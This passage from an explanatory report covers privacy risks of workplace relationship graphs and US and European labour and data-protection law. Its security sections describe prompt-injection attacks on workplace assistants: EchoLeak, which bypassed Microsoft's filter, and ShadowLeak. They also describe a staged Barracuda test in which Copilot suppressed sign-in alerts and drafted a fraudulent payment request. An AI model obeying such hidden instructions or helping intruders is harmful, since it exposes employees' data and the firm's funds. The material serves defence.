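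A group's average can reveal individual answers without any subtraction if everyone gives the same answer. If all five people in an office give their manager the lowest possible rating, the average reveals each person's rating. A larger minimum group size makes this less likely, but the group must also contain people with different answers to protect them.

Many questions about an organisation can be answered without a separate record for each person. Dalka and Zwolak (2022), in *Restoring the structure*, warn that network analysis may let management identify participants. They instead combine anonymous descriptions of individuals' own contacts into a network of teams and departments. They checked the groupings in this network against the organisation's known structure. An employer could use such a network to look for silos, but not to identify informal leaders.

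Scores for whole sites, such as those from Amazon's Atlas, protect individuals better at a warehouse with thousands of workers than at a depot with twelve, where a manager may guess who caused a bad score. Workers at either site could still face measures aimed at everyone, such as the extra hiring at Delta.

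## How attackers obtain and use a workplace graph

Replacing names with codes and setting minimum group sizes restricts what analysts and managers can see when they use a product as its maker intended. These measures don't protect against an intruder who takes over an employee's account, because that employee can see colleagues' names.

An assistant also makes a stolen account more useful to an intruder. *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026), from the data security vendor Varonis, describes how intruders in a Microsoft 365 account used to open folders one by one and search the mailbox for words like "confidential". With Copilot, they can ask one question and get a summary drawn from everything the employee can open. Before such assistants, working out who deals with whom could have taken weeks of reading old email.

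Atlassian advertises the same convenience to its customers, describing its graph as a map of how a business operates that people and agents can reach "in one interaction". In the company's own tests, agents gave 44% better answers and processed 48% less text when the graph supplied the connections. One customer used the graph to find duplicated work that would otherwise have stayed hidden. An intruder with the same access would also be spared the work of piecing these connections together.

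How much an intruder sees depends on whose account they get into. Carla's firm of 200 has 19,900 pairs of employees. Her account shows her side of the 199 pairs that include her, plus whatever she can learn from the organisation chart, shared files and messages copied to her. An analyst's account covers all 19,900 pairs, with codes in place of names, and a compliance officer's account can give access to the underlying messages.

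### Ways in

The simplest way for an attacker to reach a workplace graph is through a stolen account. Varonis reports that criminals sell access to corporate accounts in listings that give the victim's industry and revenue. It expects accounts with Copilot to fetch higher prices, though it has no evidence yet that they do.

A connected app or agent can expose more people than one stolen password can, because an administrator can approve it for everybody. Atlassian, for example, lets an administrator turn on a connector to a source such as Google Drive or GitHub for all users at once, without asking each employee for consent. Anyone who steals such an app's credentials can reach everything the app can. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce databases.

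Some exposure requires no break-in. Varonis gives the example of personnel records in a Teams channel that nobody locked down after a new employee's first weeks. Most such files used to go unnoticed because people didn't know where to look. Dray Agha of the security firm Huntress, quoted in ISMS.online's *What the Microsoft 365 Copilot SearchLeak Issue Says About AI Era Risk*, says many organisations accidentally relied on this obscurity, and that AI tools remove it for ordinary employees as well as intruders.

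A malicious insider already has access to the graph. An analyst who can export the tie file could copy it for a competitor, and an administrator could grant themselves more access. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had looked up the account details of critics of the Saudi government in return for money and a luxury watch. The case involved Twitter accounts rather than a workplace graph, but it shows that outsiders will pay an employee to identify someone.

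An attacker using the last route, prompt injection, needs neither an account nor an accomplice. The attacker hides instructions in content that an AI model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives this content and its user's request as text in the same prompt, so it may follow instructions in either. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that make such attacks dangerous: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. A workplace assistant needs private data to be useful, and reading email from outside the firm exposes it to attackers' content. Designers therefore have the most room to limit its ways of sending data out.

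### What relationships reveal on their own

Criminals and officials already treat contact records as valuable even without the content. In July 2024 AT&T announced that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers, mostly from a six-month period in 2022. The records listed which numbers had been in contact, how often, and for how long in total, but not names or what anyone said. They resembled the person-to-person file that Viva Insights exports. Bloomberg later reported that the FBI had warned its agents that the stolen logs could point to their confidential informants. A firm's email log would reveal the same kind of information.

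Impersonation is the best-documented use of knowledge about who works with whom. In 2024 the FBI received more than 21,000 complaints about fraud in which criminals pose as a boss, colleague or supplier by email, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion. These criminals have usually learned who works together by reading mail or looking at public websites. A graph could help them choose whom to impersonate. Carla, for example, acts on overtime sheets from the warehouse supervisor every week, so a false one from his account might not surprise her.

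This fraud depends on routine rather than trust, so the frequent, dull contact that misleads an analyst looking for friendships is useful to an intruder.

*AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes an attack that Barracuda, which sells email security, staged to test the method. Its staff started with one employee's account and used Copilot to suppress sign-in alerts, work out the company's structure and write to the chief executive in the employee's style. That message gave them control of the chief executive's account, where Copilot found a payment of $247,500 awaiting approval and drafted a request to the finance team to change the bank details. The test shows that an assistant can help at each stage, but not how often criminals work this way. Barracuda says that the attack is not fundamentally new and that the assistant mainly adds speed and scale.

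Other uses are plausible, but the incidents below do not document them:

- Someone with few ties may have nobody nearby to ask whether a strange request is genuine, which would make them a good target. The log could easily mislead an intruder here, since drivers and warehouse staff barely appear in it.
- If the graph includes outside addresses, a burst of messages between the chief executive, the head of finance and a law firm could reveal a merger or a lawsuit before the company announces it.
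- Contact with a journalist or a union could give an intruder something to threaten an employee with. The threat could work even if the contact was innocent, because the employee may doubt that the employer would believe so.

Governments have used contact records to look for journalists' sources. In 2013 the Associated Press learned that the United States Justice Department had secretly obtained two months of its reporters' phone records during an investigation into a leak. Careful sources and organisers use private phones, as union guides advise, so a company's graph would tend to expose people who saw no need to hide their contacts.

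### EchoLeak and two later flaws

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the employee asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned, such as leave of absence. Copilot then retrieved the email, followed its hidden instructions and passed information to the attacker. Microsoft had a filter to detect such instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording them as though they were meant for a human reader.

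The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* lists the data attackers could reach as chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint files, Teams conversations and more. This is much of the data used to build a workplace graph, but attackers could reach only what was open to the employee whose Copilot the email manipulated.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, record that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and that both companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. The flaw made the theft possible, but there is no evidence that anyone lost relationship data through it.

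*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw found later, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the feature search the inbox and send out what it found. The data left from the service's servers, so the logs of the victim's employer might have shown no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and it was gone by early August, again with no known victims.

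In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, another flaw in Copilot. A single click on a link that looked legitimate could expose a user's emails, calendars, files and one-time sign-in codes. Microsoft fixed it before any real attack. Tristan Shortland of the IT company Infinity Group, quoted by ISMS.online, points out that Copilot had opened only what the user was already allowed to open.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

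On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security company founded months earlier by four former DOGE staff, disclosed that its AI agents had got into internal systems at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and IT work. Nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

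Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or the models. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that "we shut off their access the same day". Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

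The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral says it worked within Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and took as little data as possible. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the national security risk and did not disclose all its testing. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*, Anthropic also says the researchers first spent several days failing to break into its own software, so the figure of under 12 hours covers only the attempt that worked.

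None of these accounts lists a relationship graph or a file of ties among the data reached. Some relationships must still have been visible, because a Slack message identifies its sender and a meeting transcript usually names the speakers. Whether anyone could have built a useful network from them depends on how many messages Cathedral's agents could read, and neither company has made that public. A few conversations would identify some colleagues on one project, while several months of messages from the whole company would be enough to calculate everyone's ties, even if Anthropic had never done so itself.

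### Defences and their limits

Security companies recommend narrow permissions as the first defense. In Varonis' example, an intruder who tricks a marketing coordinator into giving up a password should be able to see the marketing calendar but not last quarter's revenue. Varonis sells software that removes excess permissions automatically, so it has an interest in the advice, but the reasoning is sound. Narrow permissions do less to protect information about relationships, because employees need to see whom they write to, and an attacker impersonating a colleague wants the same information.

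An employee may have harmless-looking access to email, a task tracker and a customer database. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps told ISMS.online that an assistant working across all of them can reveal much more than any one application. Atlassian lets administrators give agents permission to read and write without permission to delete. This prevents an agent from wiping out a project, but copying a network takes only permission to read. Agents with permission to write can also add relationships to Atlassian's graph, so an intruder could in principle add a false one that makes an assistant present a stranger as a regular supplier.

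Audit logs record who did what. Atlassian logs each command sent through its command-line tool, with the user and the time, and customers can export the log to their own security software. Anthropic's monitoring apparently noticed part of Cathedral's activity. But Varonis warns that an intruder who once left dozens of file openings in the logs may now leave only a few Copilot queries, which older alarms can miss. A question about who works with whom may also look ordinary, because one in ten searches at work concerns people, according to Glean. A detailed log is itself sensitive, because it shows which employees looked up which colleagues.

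According to IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*, Daniel Avulov, a researcher on Barracuda's test, advises companies to use the monitoring data they already have and to focus on detecting intruders quickly. Quick detection protects employees' informal networks less well than it protects bank transfers, because a company can sometimes stop a payment but can't take back what an intruder has learned about who trusts whom.

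Hidden instructions need a separate defence. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text apart from internal documents so that the assistant never treats it as a command. They acknowledge that this restriction might make the assistant ignore useful information. Shortland advises companies to assume that someone will eventually trick the AI, and to limit what it can retrieve even when the user has permission to open more. Tim Freestone of the security company Kiteworks says banning assistants might not help, because staff would turn to personal accounts that the employer can't monitor.

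Short retention periods limit how far back an intruder can see. Deleting everything older than three months, for example, would remove records of relationships that have ended and make it harder to see someone slowly withdrawing. It would do little to hide the current network, because three months of logs show most of it, as the Healthways email study suggests. Many firms also have to keep email for years for legal reasons.

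A company can also avoid storing some data in the graph. Microsoft offers early-access connectors that read a sensitive source live without copying it into the index, and Atlassian has a similar option. An intruder using an employee's account could still query the source, but there would be no second copy to steal.

The same principle could apply to relationships, and Shortland says companies should not assume that everything needs to be discoverable through Microsoft Graph. An assistant can find the latest draft of a budget without a score for how close two people are or how fast one answers the other. A firm could exclude contact with its lawyers, union representatives and whistleblowing officers from its tie calculations. Someone with access to all the mailboxes could still work out these ties from the messages, but an intruder with one ordinary account could not get them by asking the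 assistant.

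## Limits set by United States labour and privacy law

No federal law deals directly with what an employer may infer from its own records, so a US firm that keeps union representatives out of its tie calculations usually does so by choice. Labour law protects certain things workers do together, and privacy law protects certain kinds of communication and data, though seldom the messages in a work account. An employer could break these laws by collecting data, drawing an inference from it, or acting on that inference. The rules on drawing inferences are the least developed.

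### Protected concerted activity

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector workers the right to act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, in a July 2026 white paper for EPIC and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, give as examples two warehouse workers talking about their pay and shop staff discussing a scheduling policy in a group chat.

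The Act doesn't cover farm workers, domestic workers, independent contractors, supervisors or government employees. It protects Carla, but probably not her manager, Ana. Staff at the EPA would have to rely on other rules, such as the civil service ban on personnel decisions based on political affiliation.

Federal labour law protects dissent only if it concerns work. Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings* reports on a memo about two workers whom Microsoft fired for organising a protest at its headquarters against the war in Gaza. A government labour lawyer concluded that the firings were lawful because the protest was not clearly enough connected to their work. An open letter about overtime at Carla's firm would have that connection. Some states, including California and New York, separately protect certain political activity by employees.

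The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act. Its general counsel investigates workers' complaints, called charges, and chooses which to prosecute. The five-seat Board then decides the cases. Workers generally can't take these claims to court themselves.

### Watching workers, and seeming to

An employer breaks the Act if it interferes with workers using these rights, and some surveillance counts as interference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NLRB General Counsel Pushes for "Vigorous Enforcement" of Employers' Use of Technology* (2022) cites a 1986 ruling that "mere observation of open, public union activity" is lawful. The Board looks for unusual conduct. Managers have broken the Act by watching workers through binoculars, photographing them because of union activity, and starting to sit with them at breaks during a campaign.

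Employers may generally continue monitoring that they began before workers started organising. A firm that has logged email for years to improve its search tool is not spying on a union just because organisers appear in the log. Frerick and colleagues object that this rule rewards employers for installing intrusive monitoring early.

An employer's use of the same tool can become unlawful if its purpose changes. In her memo *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*, Abruzzo (2022), then the NLRB's general counsel, explains that employers may not use existing technology to discover protected activity, whether openly or covertly. In a 2018 case, a food company had reviewed break-room camera footage to see employees handing out union literature. In a 2019 case, an employer had monitored pro-union employees' Facebook posts. Querying a workplace graph to find organisers looks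 much like reviewing the camera footage.

An employer can also break the Act by creating the impression of surveillance, even if nobody was watching. The Board asks whether reasonable employees would assume from what a manager said that their union activities were under surveillance. One employer failed this test by telling staff that voice-activated security cameras were monitoring union activity.

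The Board still applies these rules. On 2 July, it found that a contracted guard at Amazon's Staten Island site had surveilled an employee's union activities and that a second guard had created the impression of surveillance (NLRB, 2026). It held Amazon responsible for both guards' conduct, which did not involve software.

### Inferences that workers never see

Suppose the personnel director at Carla's firm asks an AI assistant which employees are probably organising. The assistant uses only messages that the firm lawfully holds, and the director tells nobody.

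In 2020, Recode asked Wilma Liebman, who chaired the Board under President Obama, about Amazon's plan to map unions and other threats. She thought that compiling the data in Amazon's memo was unlikely to be illegal by itself, but wrote that legal issues would arise "once employees become aware of such surveillance". She considered open surveillance coercive even if managers threaten nobody, because employees would understand that the company's supporters would do well and the union's would suffer.

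Much of the data in that memo, such as the location of union branches, described the world outside the company, so her view is a weaker guide to employees' own messages. Abruzzo cites a 1941 appeal court decision for the rule that covert surveillance also breaks the Act, and the Board has held that employees have a right to keep their union activities confidential. A secret search for organisers defeats that right even if it frightens nobody.

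The rules are harder to apply to predictions. If Carla has done nothing yet, the director has not observed any protected activity by her. Abruzzo says employers break the Act if they coercively question employees with personality tests designed to measure their propensity to seek a union, but a model can score employees from a graph without any questioning. The surveillance precedents she cites concern cameras, photographs and social media, not scores calculated from messages. A targeted search for organisers is probably unlawful. A general score for influence or resignation risk is probably lawful until someone uses it against protected activity, but the Board has not settled either question.

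### Acting on an inference

The law is clearer once an employer fires, demotes or moves someone. Under a test the National Labor Relations Board adopted in 1980, the worker's side must show that protected activity took place, that the employer knew of it, and that hostility to it was part of the motive. The employer can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the protected activity.

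Punishing workers for what they might do can also be unlawful. In a 2011 case, the Board ruled that Parexel had broken the law by firing an employee as a "preemptive strike" to stop staff from discussing their pay. The Board has also long held that an employer may not punish someone it believes is organising, even if that belief is wrong, so a mistaken prediction is no defence. Abruzzo adds that if an algorithm screens applicants or issues discipline on the basis of protected activity, the employer and the software's supplier may both be liable.

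Proof is the main difficulty. A worker who doesn't know that a score exists can't show that a manager relied on it. Monitoring also gives employers many other reasons for discipline, because most people miss a target or break a minor rule at some point. Frerick and colleagues point out that an employer could keep what it learned for months and use it once the link to a union meeting was no longer obvious.

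Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026) reports that anyone who files a charge with the NLRB must submit initial evidence within two weeks. A dismissed organiser can supply dates and witnesses, but not a ranking that only an analyst saw. The National Labor Relations Act carries no fines, so an employer who loses typically has to offer the job back with lost pay and post a notice.

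### The 2022 memo and its withdrawal

Besides summarising existing law, Abruzzo's memo proposed a new test that would have eased the problem of proof. She planned to ask the Board to apply it in four steps:

1. It would presume a violation if an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from protected activity.
2. The employer could answer by showing that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need.
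3. The Board would then weigh that need against the employees' rights.
4. An employer who won would still have to tell employees which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances required secrecy.

The first step looked at the effect of monitoring, so an innocent reason for building a graph would not have ended the inquiry. The last step would have required employers to tell employees that the graph was in use and what it was for, which employees may never learn under existing law.

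Paretti, Henderson and Devlin objected in *NLRB General Counsel Calls for Board to Crack Down on Electronic Surveillance* that employers would increasingly have to justify their use of technology. They wrote for Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers and that, according to Frerick and colleagues, has used heat maps of where unions might organise. They were right that Abruzzo meant to shift the burden to employers. Her argument is strongest for secret tools, since only the employer knows what they do, and weaker for an ordinary security log, which a firm might have to defend because someone found it intimidating.

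The memo was a prosecutor's plan, and the Board never adopted its test. On 14 February 2025 the acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew the memo along with many others. He cited a growing backlog, writing that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing" (NLRB, *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*). Employers' lawyers welcomed the change. Payne & Fears' *The NLRB Rescinds Certain General Counsel Memoranda* (2025) criticized Abruzzo's guidance and the Board's recent decisions for coming at the expense of long-established precedent. Cowen could not withdraw the Board decisions Abruzzo cited, so the rulings on camera footage and Facebook posts still stand.

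### The Board in late 2026

The Board regained enough members to decide cases in January 2026. After Senate confirmations in August, Republicans held a 3–1 majority with one seat vacant (Parsons Behle, *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents*, 2026). By custom, the Board reverses precedent only with three votes (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Watch This Space*, 2026), so Republicans can now do this without the Democratic member. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports the new majority's first reversal, in September, of a decision that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity.

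General counsel Crystal Carey's 26 August memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026), lists 13 areas in which she wants the Board to change course. Surveillance is not among them, though she says the list is not complete. In the meantime, regional offices must prosecute cases under existing law.

Two items on Carey's list would still weaken the remedies for unlawful surveillance. Under the 2023 *Cemex* decision, an employer whose violations are serious enough to invalidate a union election can be ordered to bargain with the union anyway. Carey wants to return to an older, narrower rule. The Ninth Circuit upheld *Cemex* in 2026, but the Sixth Circuit ruled against it. She also wants the Board to reconsider a 2022 decision that broadened the compensation workers can receive.

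Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports that in October the Board upheld a Tesla rule restricting the use of company technology at a New York plant where employees were organising. Such rules give organisers another reason to use their own phones, which would leave fewer traces of a union drive in the employer's data and so in its workplace graph.

### Federal privacy law

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intercepting calls and messages in transit, and the part of it known as the Stored Communications Act prohibits accessing stored messages without permission. Neither prohibition does much to restrict an employer's use of its own email system.

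An employer may intercept messages if the worker consents, and it can obtain consent through a form or a handbook. Courts sometimes infer consent when someone who knows about the monitoring makes a personal call on a business-only phone. Employers may also listen to calls in the ordinary course of business, but must stop once they realise a call is personal. According to Frerick and colleagues, it is unclear whether a call about organising is personal or business. The ban on interception protects the contents of messages, so it gives little protection to a log of who wrote to whom.

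The Stored Communications Act lets the provider of a service read what is stored on it. Employers are usually the providers of work email, and courts generally allow them to read it. A manager who gets into an employee's password-protected private account without permission has a much weaker legal defence. The Act therefore gives the most protection to the private accounts that organisers are told to use, and almost none to the data in a workplace graph.

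### Dossiers and consultants

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 may apply to outside companies that score workers. It covers reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life that a company regularly compiles for others to use in decisions such as hiring. An employer must get the worker's permission before buying such a report, and must give the worker a copy before making an unfavorable decision based on it. The worker can also dispute errors and sue.

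In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act, said that the Act applied to background dossiers and algorithmic scores about workers. The Bureau has since withdrawn the guidance, but workers can still make the argument in court. Workers filed the first suit to do so, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in early 2026 over software that assesses job applicants. The case was still under way when Frerick and colleagues wrote.

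They argue that the Act also covers union-risk reports on individuals, such as the dossiers that consultants compiled on hospital staff. The argument is plausible when a consultant combines social media posts, public records and managers' opinions. It fails when an employer's analyst calculates a score from the employer's own email, because no outside agency has supplied a report. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a vendor that trained a resignation model on several employers' data and then sold scores for individuals. Even where the Act applies, a claim might fail because the worker signed a consent form on the first day.

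A separate law from 1959 requires employers and consultants to report spending on campaigns to influence workers' decisions about unions. Employers must also report spending to obtain information about the activities of workers or a union in a labour dispute. The Labor Department counts the time a company spends analysing data from its surveillance equipment towards this spending, and that could include an analyst's work on a graph.

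Many consultants avoid reporting because the law exempts advice to employers. In 2016 the department estimated that closing this gap would increase consultants' annual reports from 387 to 4,194 and employers' from 957 to 2,777. Frerick and colleagues add that many who must report don't, and that the law has no financial penalties. The reports also arrive late and contain little information.

### State laws

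Most state rules require employers to give notice of monitoring or of automated decisions:

| State | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| New York | Tell new employees about electronic monitoring, get their acknowledgement and display the notice |
| Connecticut | Give written notice of the types of monitoring that may occur; a 2026 law adds notice of automated employment decisions |
| Delaware | Give written notice of monitoring of phone, email and internet use |
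| Maine (2026) | Disclose surveillance before it starts; let employees refuse tracking apps on their own devices |
| Colorado (from 2027) | Give notice when an automated system materially influences an employment decision, correct wrong data, and offer human review of adverse decisions |
| Illinois (from 2026) | Do not use automated systems in ways that discriminate on protected characteristics |

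A notice that the company monitors email does not have to tell Carla that software calculates her betweenness, or that someone might look at it during a union drive. Only one of the four states' surveillance notice laws lets an individual worker sue, according to Frerick and colleagues, and none deals directly with using the data against organising.

California is the only one of the 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws whose law protects workers. At the larger businesses covered by the law, employees can ask what data their employer holds about them, have it corrected or deleted within limits, and stop its sale. A union can make the request on their behalf. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people's right to see their data includes inferences a business has drawn about them, so an employee might be able to ask for their flight-risk score.

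The California law also limits employers to data that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to purposes they have disclosed. Frerick and colleagues argue that interfering with a union campaign can never be such a purpose. The argument is sensible, but workers can't sue over a breach of this rule, so enforcement depends on state regulators.

California's regulations on automated decisions, which employers must comply with by 1 January 2027, cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions. If a manager reads a ranked list and then makes a real decision of their own, the regulations probably don't cover the ranking. Workers' right to opt out also has exceptions, including for some systems that allocate work or set pay.

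### Bills and proposals

California's legislature passed a broader bill on automated decisions at work in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In Congress, Frerick and colleagues support three bills, none of which had become law when their white paper appeared:

- The Stop Spying Bosses Act would limit employers to data strictly necessary for a legitimate job-related purpose. It would forbid using workers' data to monitor their union activity, political views or off-duty conduct.
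- The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems for workplace decisions, and would let workers choose human review.
- The Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act would strengthen labour law generally, let workers sue, and close the exemption for consultants' advice.

Senators led by Ed Markey introduced the first two bills in 2026. The latest version of the PRO Act dates from 2025. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

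The Stop Spying Bosses Act comes closest to regulating the inferences themselves, because it restricts what an employer can use data for. But an employer could still keep the email log for search and security, and enforcers would have to find out what else it did with the log.

Frerick and colleagues want states to adopt the same "strictly necessary" standard, to stop employers from using consent to get around it, and to let workers sue. They propose that the Board adopt something like Abruzzo's presumption, with the heaviest burden on the most intrusive tools, such as continuous audio recording in break rooms. They would also require employers to disclose surveillance. Their boldest proposal is to treat algorithmic management as unlawful in itself where it is so pervasive that workers can't realistically organise. In such cases the Board could order an employer to bargain even without proof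 that most workers wanted the union. They acknowledge that the current Board is unlikely to adopt ambitious changes, and that a later one could reverse them.

Employers defend monitoring as a way to protect safety, prevent theft and measure performance. Opponents of the PRO Act say it would violate employees' privacy by giving unions lists of eligible voters. Frerick and colleagues reply that employers would hand over the lists only after the NLRB had approved an election, and that workers most need privacy from their employer. This distinguishes disclosure to a union from disclosure to an employer, but a worker who wants contact with neither would still lose some privacy.

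### What unions have negotiated

A union can negotiate limits that the law doesn't set. Abruzzo notes that unionized employers must bargain over new tracking technology and the use of its data, citing a 2004 case about surveillance cameras at the brewer Anheuser-Busch. These employers must also share relevant evidence with the union. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that in May the Board ruled against a Florida gaming company that had refused to let a union view video of an incident that led to discipline. A union could make a similar argument for seeing a score that contributed to a dismissal, if it knew the score existed.

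*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one term on electronic monitoring or automated management. The most common term required the employer to notify workers about such tools, and the least common gave workers access to the data. Others limited what the employer could collect or let workers dispute decisions based on it. Nearly half of the members didn't know enough about their contract to answer, so the true share could be higher.

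A union can also enforce these terms. In 2026 the union at the New York Times filed a charge and contract grievances accusing the newspaper of secretly using AI to monitor union members' performance. That remains an allegation.

### An analyst ranks employees during a union drive

Suppose the warehouse crew at Carla's firm starts signing union cards in May. The firm has exported a person-to-person file every month for two years to look for overloaded staff. The May export, on its own, is probably lawful because the firm hasn't changed its practice. It doesn't obviously violate the privacy statutes either.

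In the second week of May, the personnel director asks the analyst to name the ten most central people in the warehouse and payroll. The request is new, follows the union drive, and covers the places where people are signing. If the director wants to know who is behind the drive, the request looks like unlawful surveillance even if nobody else knows about it. But the director might say that the firm only wanted to find respected colleagues and explain its position to them. Employers have a legal right to argue against a union, and a centrality score doesn't show who supports one. Emails showing why the director wanted the list would probably decide the case.

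The list puts Carla first because of the overtime queries. If Ana tells her, "We know the warehouse comes to you about the union," Ana may create an unlawful impression of surveillance, even if no list had been made. This would be the easiest violation to prove because Carla heard the remark herself.

If Ana says nothing and the firm moves Carla to an office across town, Carla may have a stronger claim but less evidence. She could win even if she had never discussed the union, provided the firm moved her because it thought she had. The firm would probably say it had already planned to reorganise payroll. To answer that, the NLRB's investigators would need the query, its date and the director's messages. Another analyst looking through past queries might notice one that covered only the warehouse and payroll. If nobody told Carla about the list, she might never learn that it existed.

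## Limits set by European and British law

If Carla's firm were in the European Union, it would need a legal basis to calculate her centrality, whether or not anyone was signing union cards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers almost any computerised handling of information about an identifiable person, including calculating a score from it. A European case can depend on why the employer kept the data, whereas a US case about monitoring organisers usually depends on what the employer was trying to find out or did next.

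### Legal reasons for building a graph

The GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data. One is consent, but it seldom works between an employer and an employee. Consent is valid only if the person can refuse without suffering for it, and few employees would feel free to refuse their employer. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's national regulators, therefore considers consent unsuitable for most uses of data at work. A handbook clause can be enough to establish consent to monitoring in the United States, but usually not in Europe.

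Employers mostly rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. They must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and be able to show that employees' interests don't outweigh it. Finding overloaded staff is a genuine interest, but it may not require a file with a row for every pair of employees, since totals for each team might be enough.

Purpose limitation is the rule that most directly affects a graph. An employer must decide what it wants the data for before collecting them, tell employees, and not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Whether a new use is compatible depends on its link to the original purpose, what employees would expect, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use could affect the people concerned. Carla's firm logs email so that search works and the security team can spot intruders. All four factors would count against using those logs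 to rank the warehouse and payroll staff a week after union cards appear.

Höller and Wedde (2018), in *Die Vermessung der Belegschaft* ("Measuring the Workforce"), applied these rules to what they call the enterprise social graph. They argue that storing employees' relationships without a defined purpose is unlawful stockpiling. In their view, an employer may record hours and work done, but may not keep the resulting data indefinitely or analyse them however it likes. They wrote for a research foundation close to the German trade unions. A vendor would answer that helping people find colleagues and documents is a defined purpose. That is a fair defence of the assistant, but it doesn't justify an analyst exporting the whole network to see what turns up.

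Before using data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people, an employer must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks, the safeguards and why the use is necessary. Systematic monitoring of staff usually requires one. Employers don't have to publish these assessments.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned loans, but by analogy the restriction might cover a resignation-risk score that managers nearly always follow when deciding promotions, even though a manager makes the final decision. It would probably not cover a score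 that managers weigh against other evidence.

Employees can also demand a copy of their data, which should include any score attached to their name or code. Carla could therefore find out about the list if she thought to ask.

### Union membership and political opinions

The GDPR gives stricter protection to special category data, which includes trade union membership, political opinions, religious beliefs and health. An employer may use such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, a duty under employment law, or the person having obviously made the information public. For example, an employer may need to know who belongs to a union to deduct dues from pay. An employer that secretly infers who is organising a union would struggle to rely on any of the exceptions.

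The leading case on whether a guess counts as special category data is C-184/20, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in August 2022 that the stricter rule applies to data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their interests, and an ethics commission to publish the declarations online, including the name of the official's spouse or partner. A name is not on the list of special categories, but readers could infer an official's sexual orientation from it, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* explains. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* lists trade union membership and political views among the information the ruling covers.

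Two later rulings matter just as much for predictions. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court said the rule applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. In 2024 it held that data from online medicine orders are health data even when the customer is only probably the person who will take the medicine. A list of suspected union members may be mostly wrong, as earlier sections explained, but its errors would not exempt it from the rule.

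No court has decided how far this applies to a workplace graph. On the broadest reading, an ordinary email log is special category data because it shows who writes to the union representative, and every employer in Europe would need an exception to run a mail server. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result. It could ask whether anyone is drawing the inference, which is roughly the approach Britain's regulator takes. Under its guidance, the stricter rule doesn't cover an educated guess unless the organisation intends to make that guess or to treat someone differently because of it.

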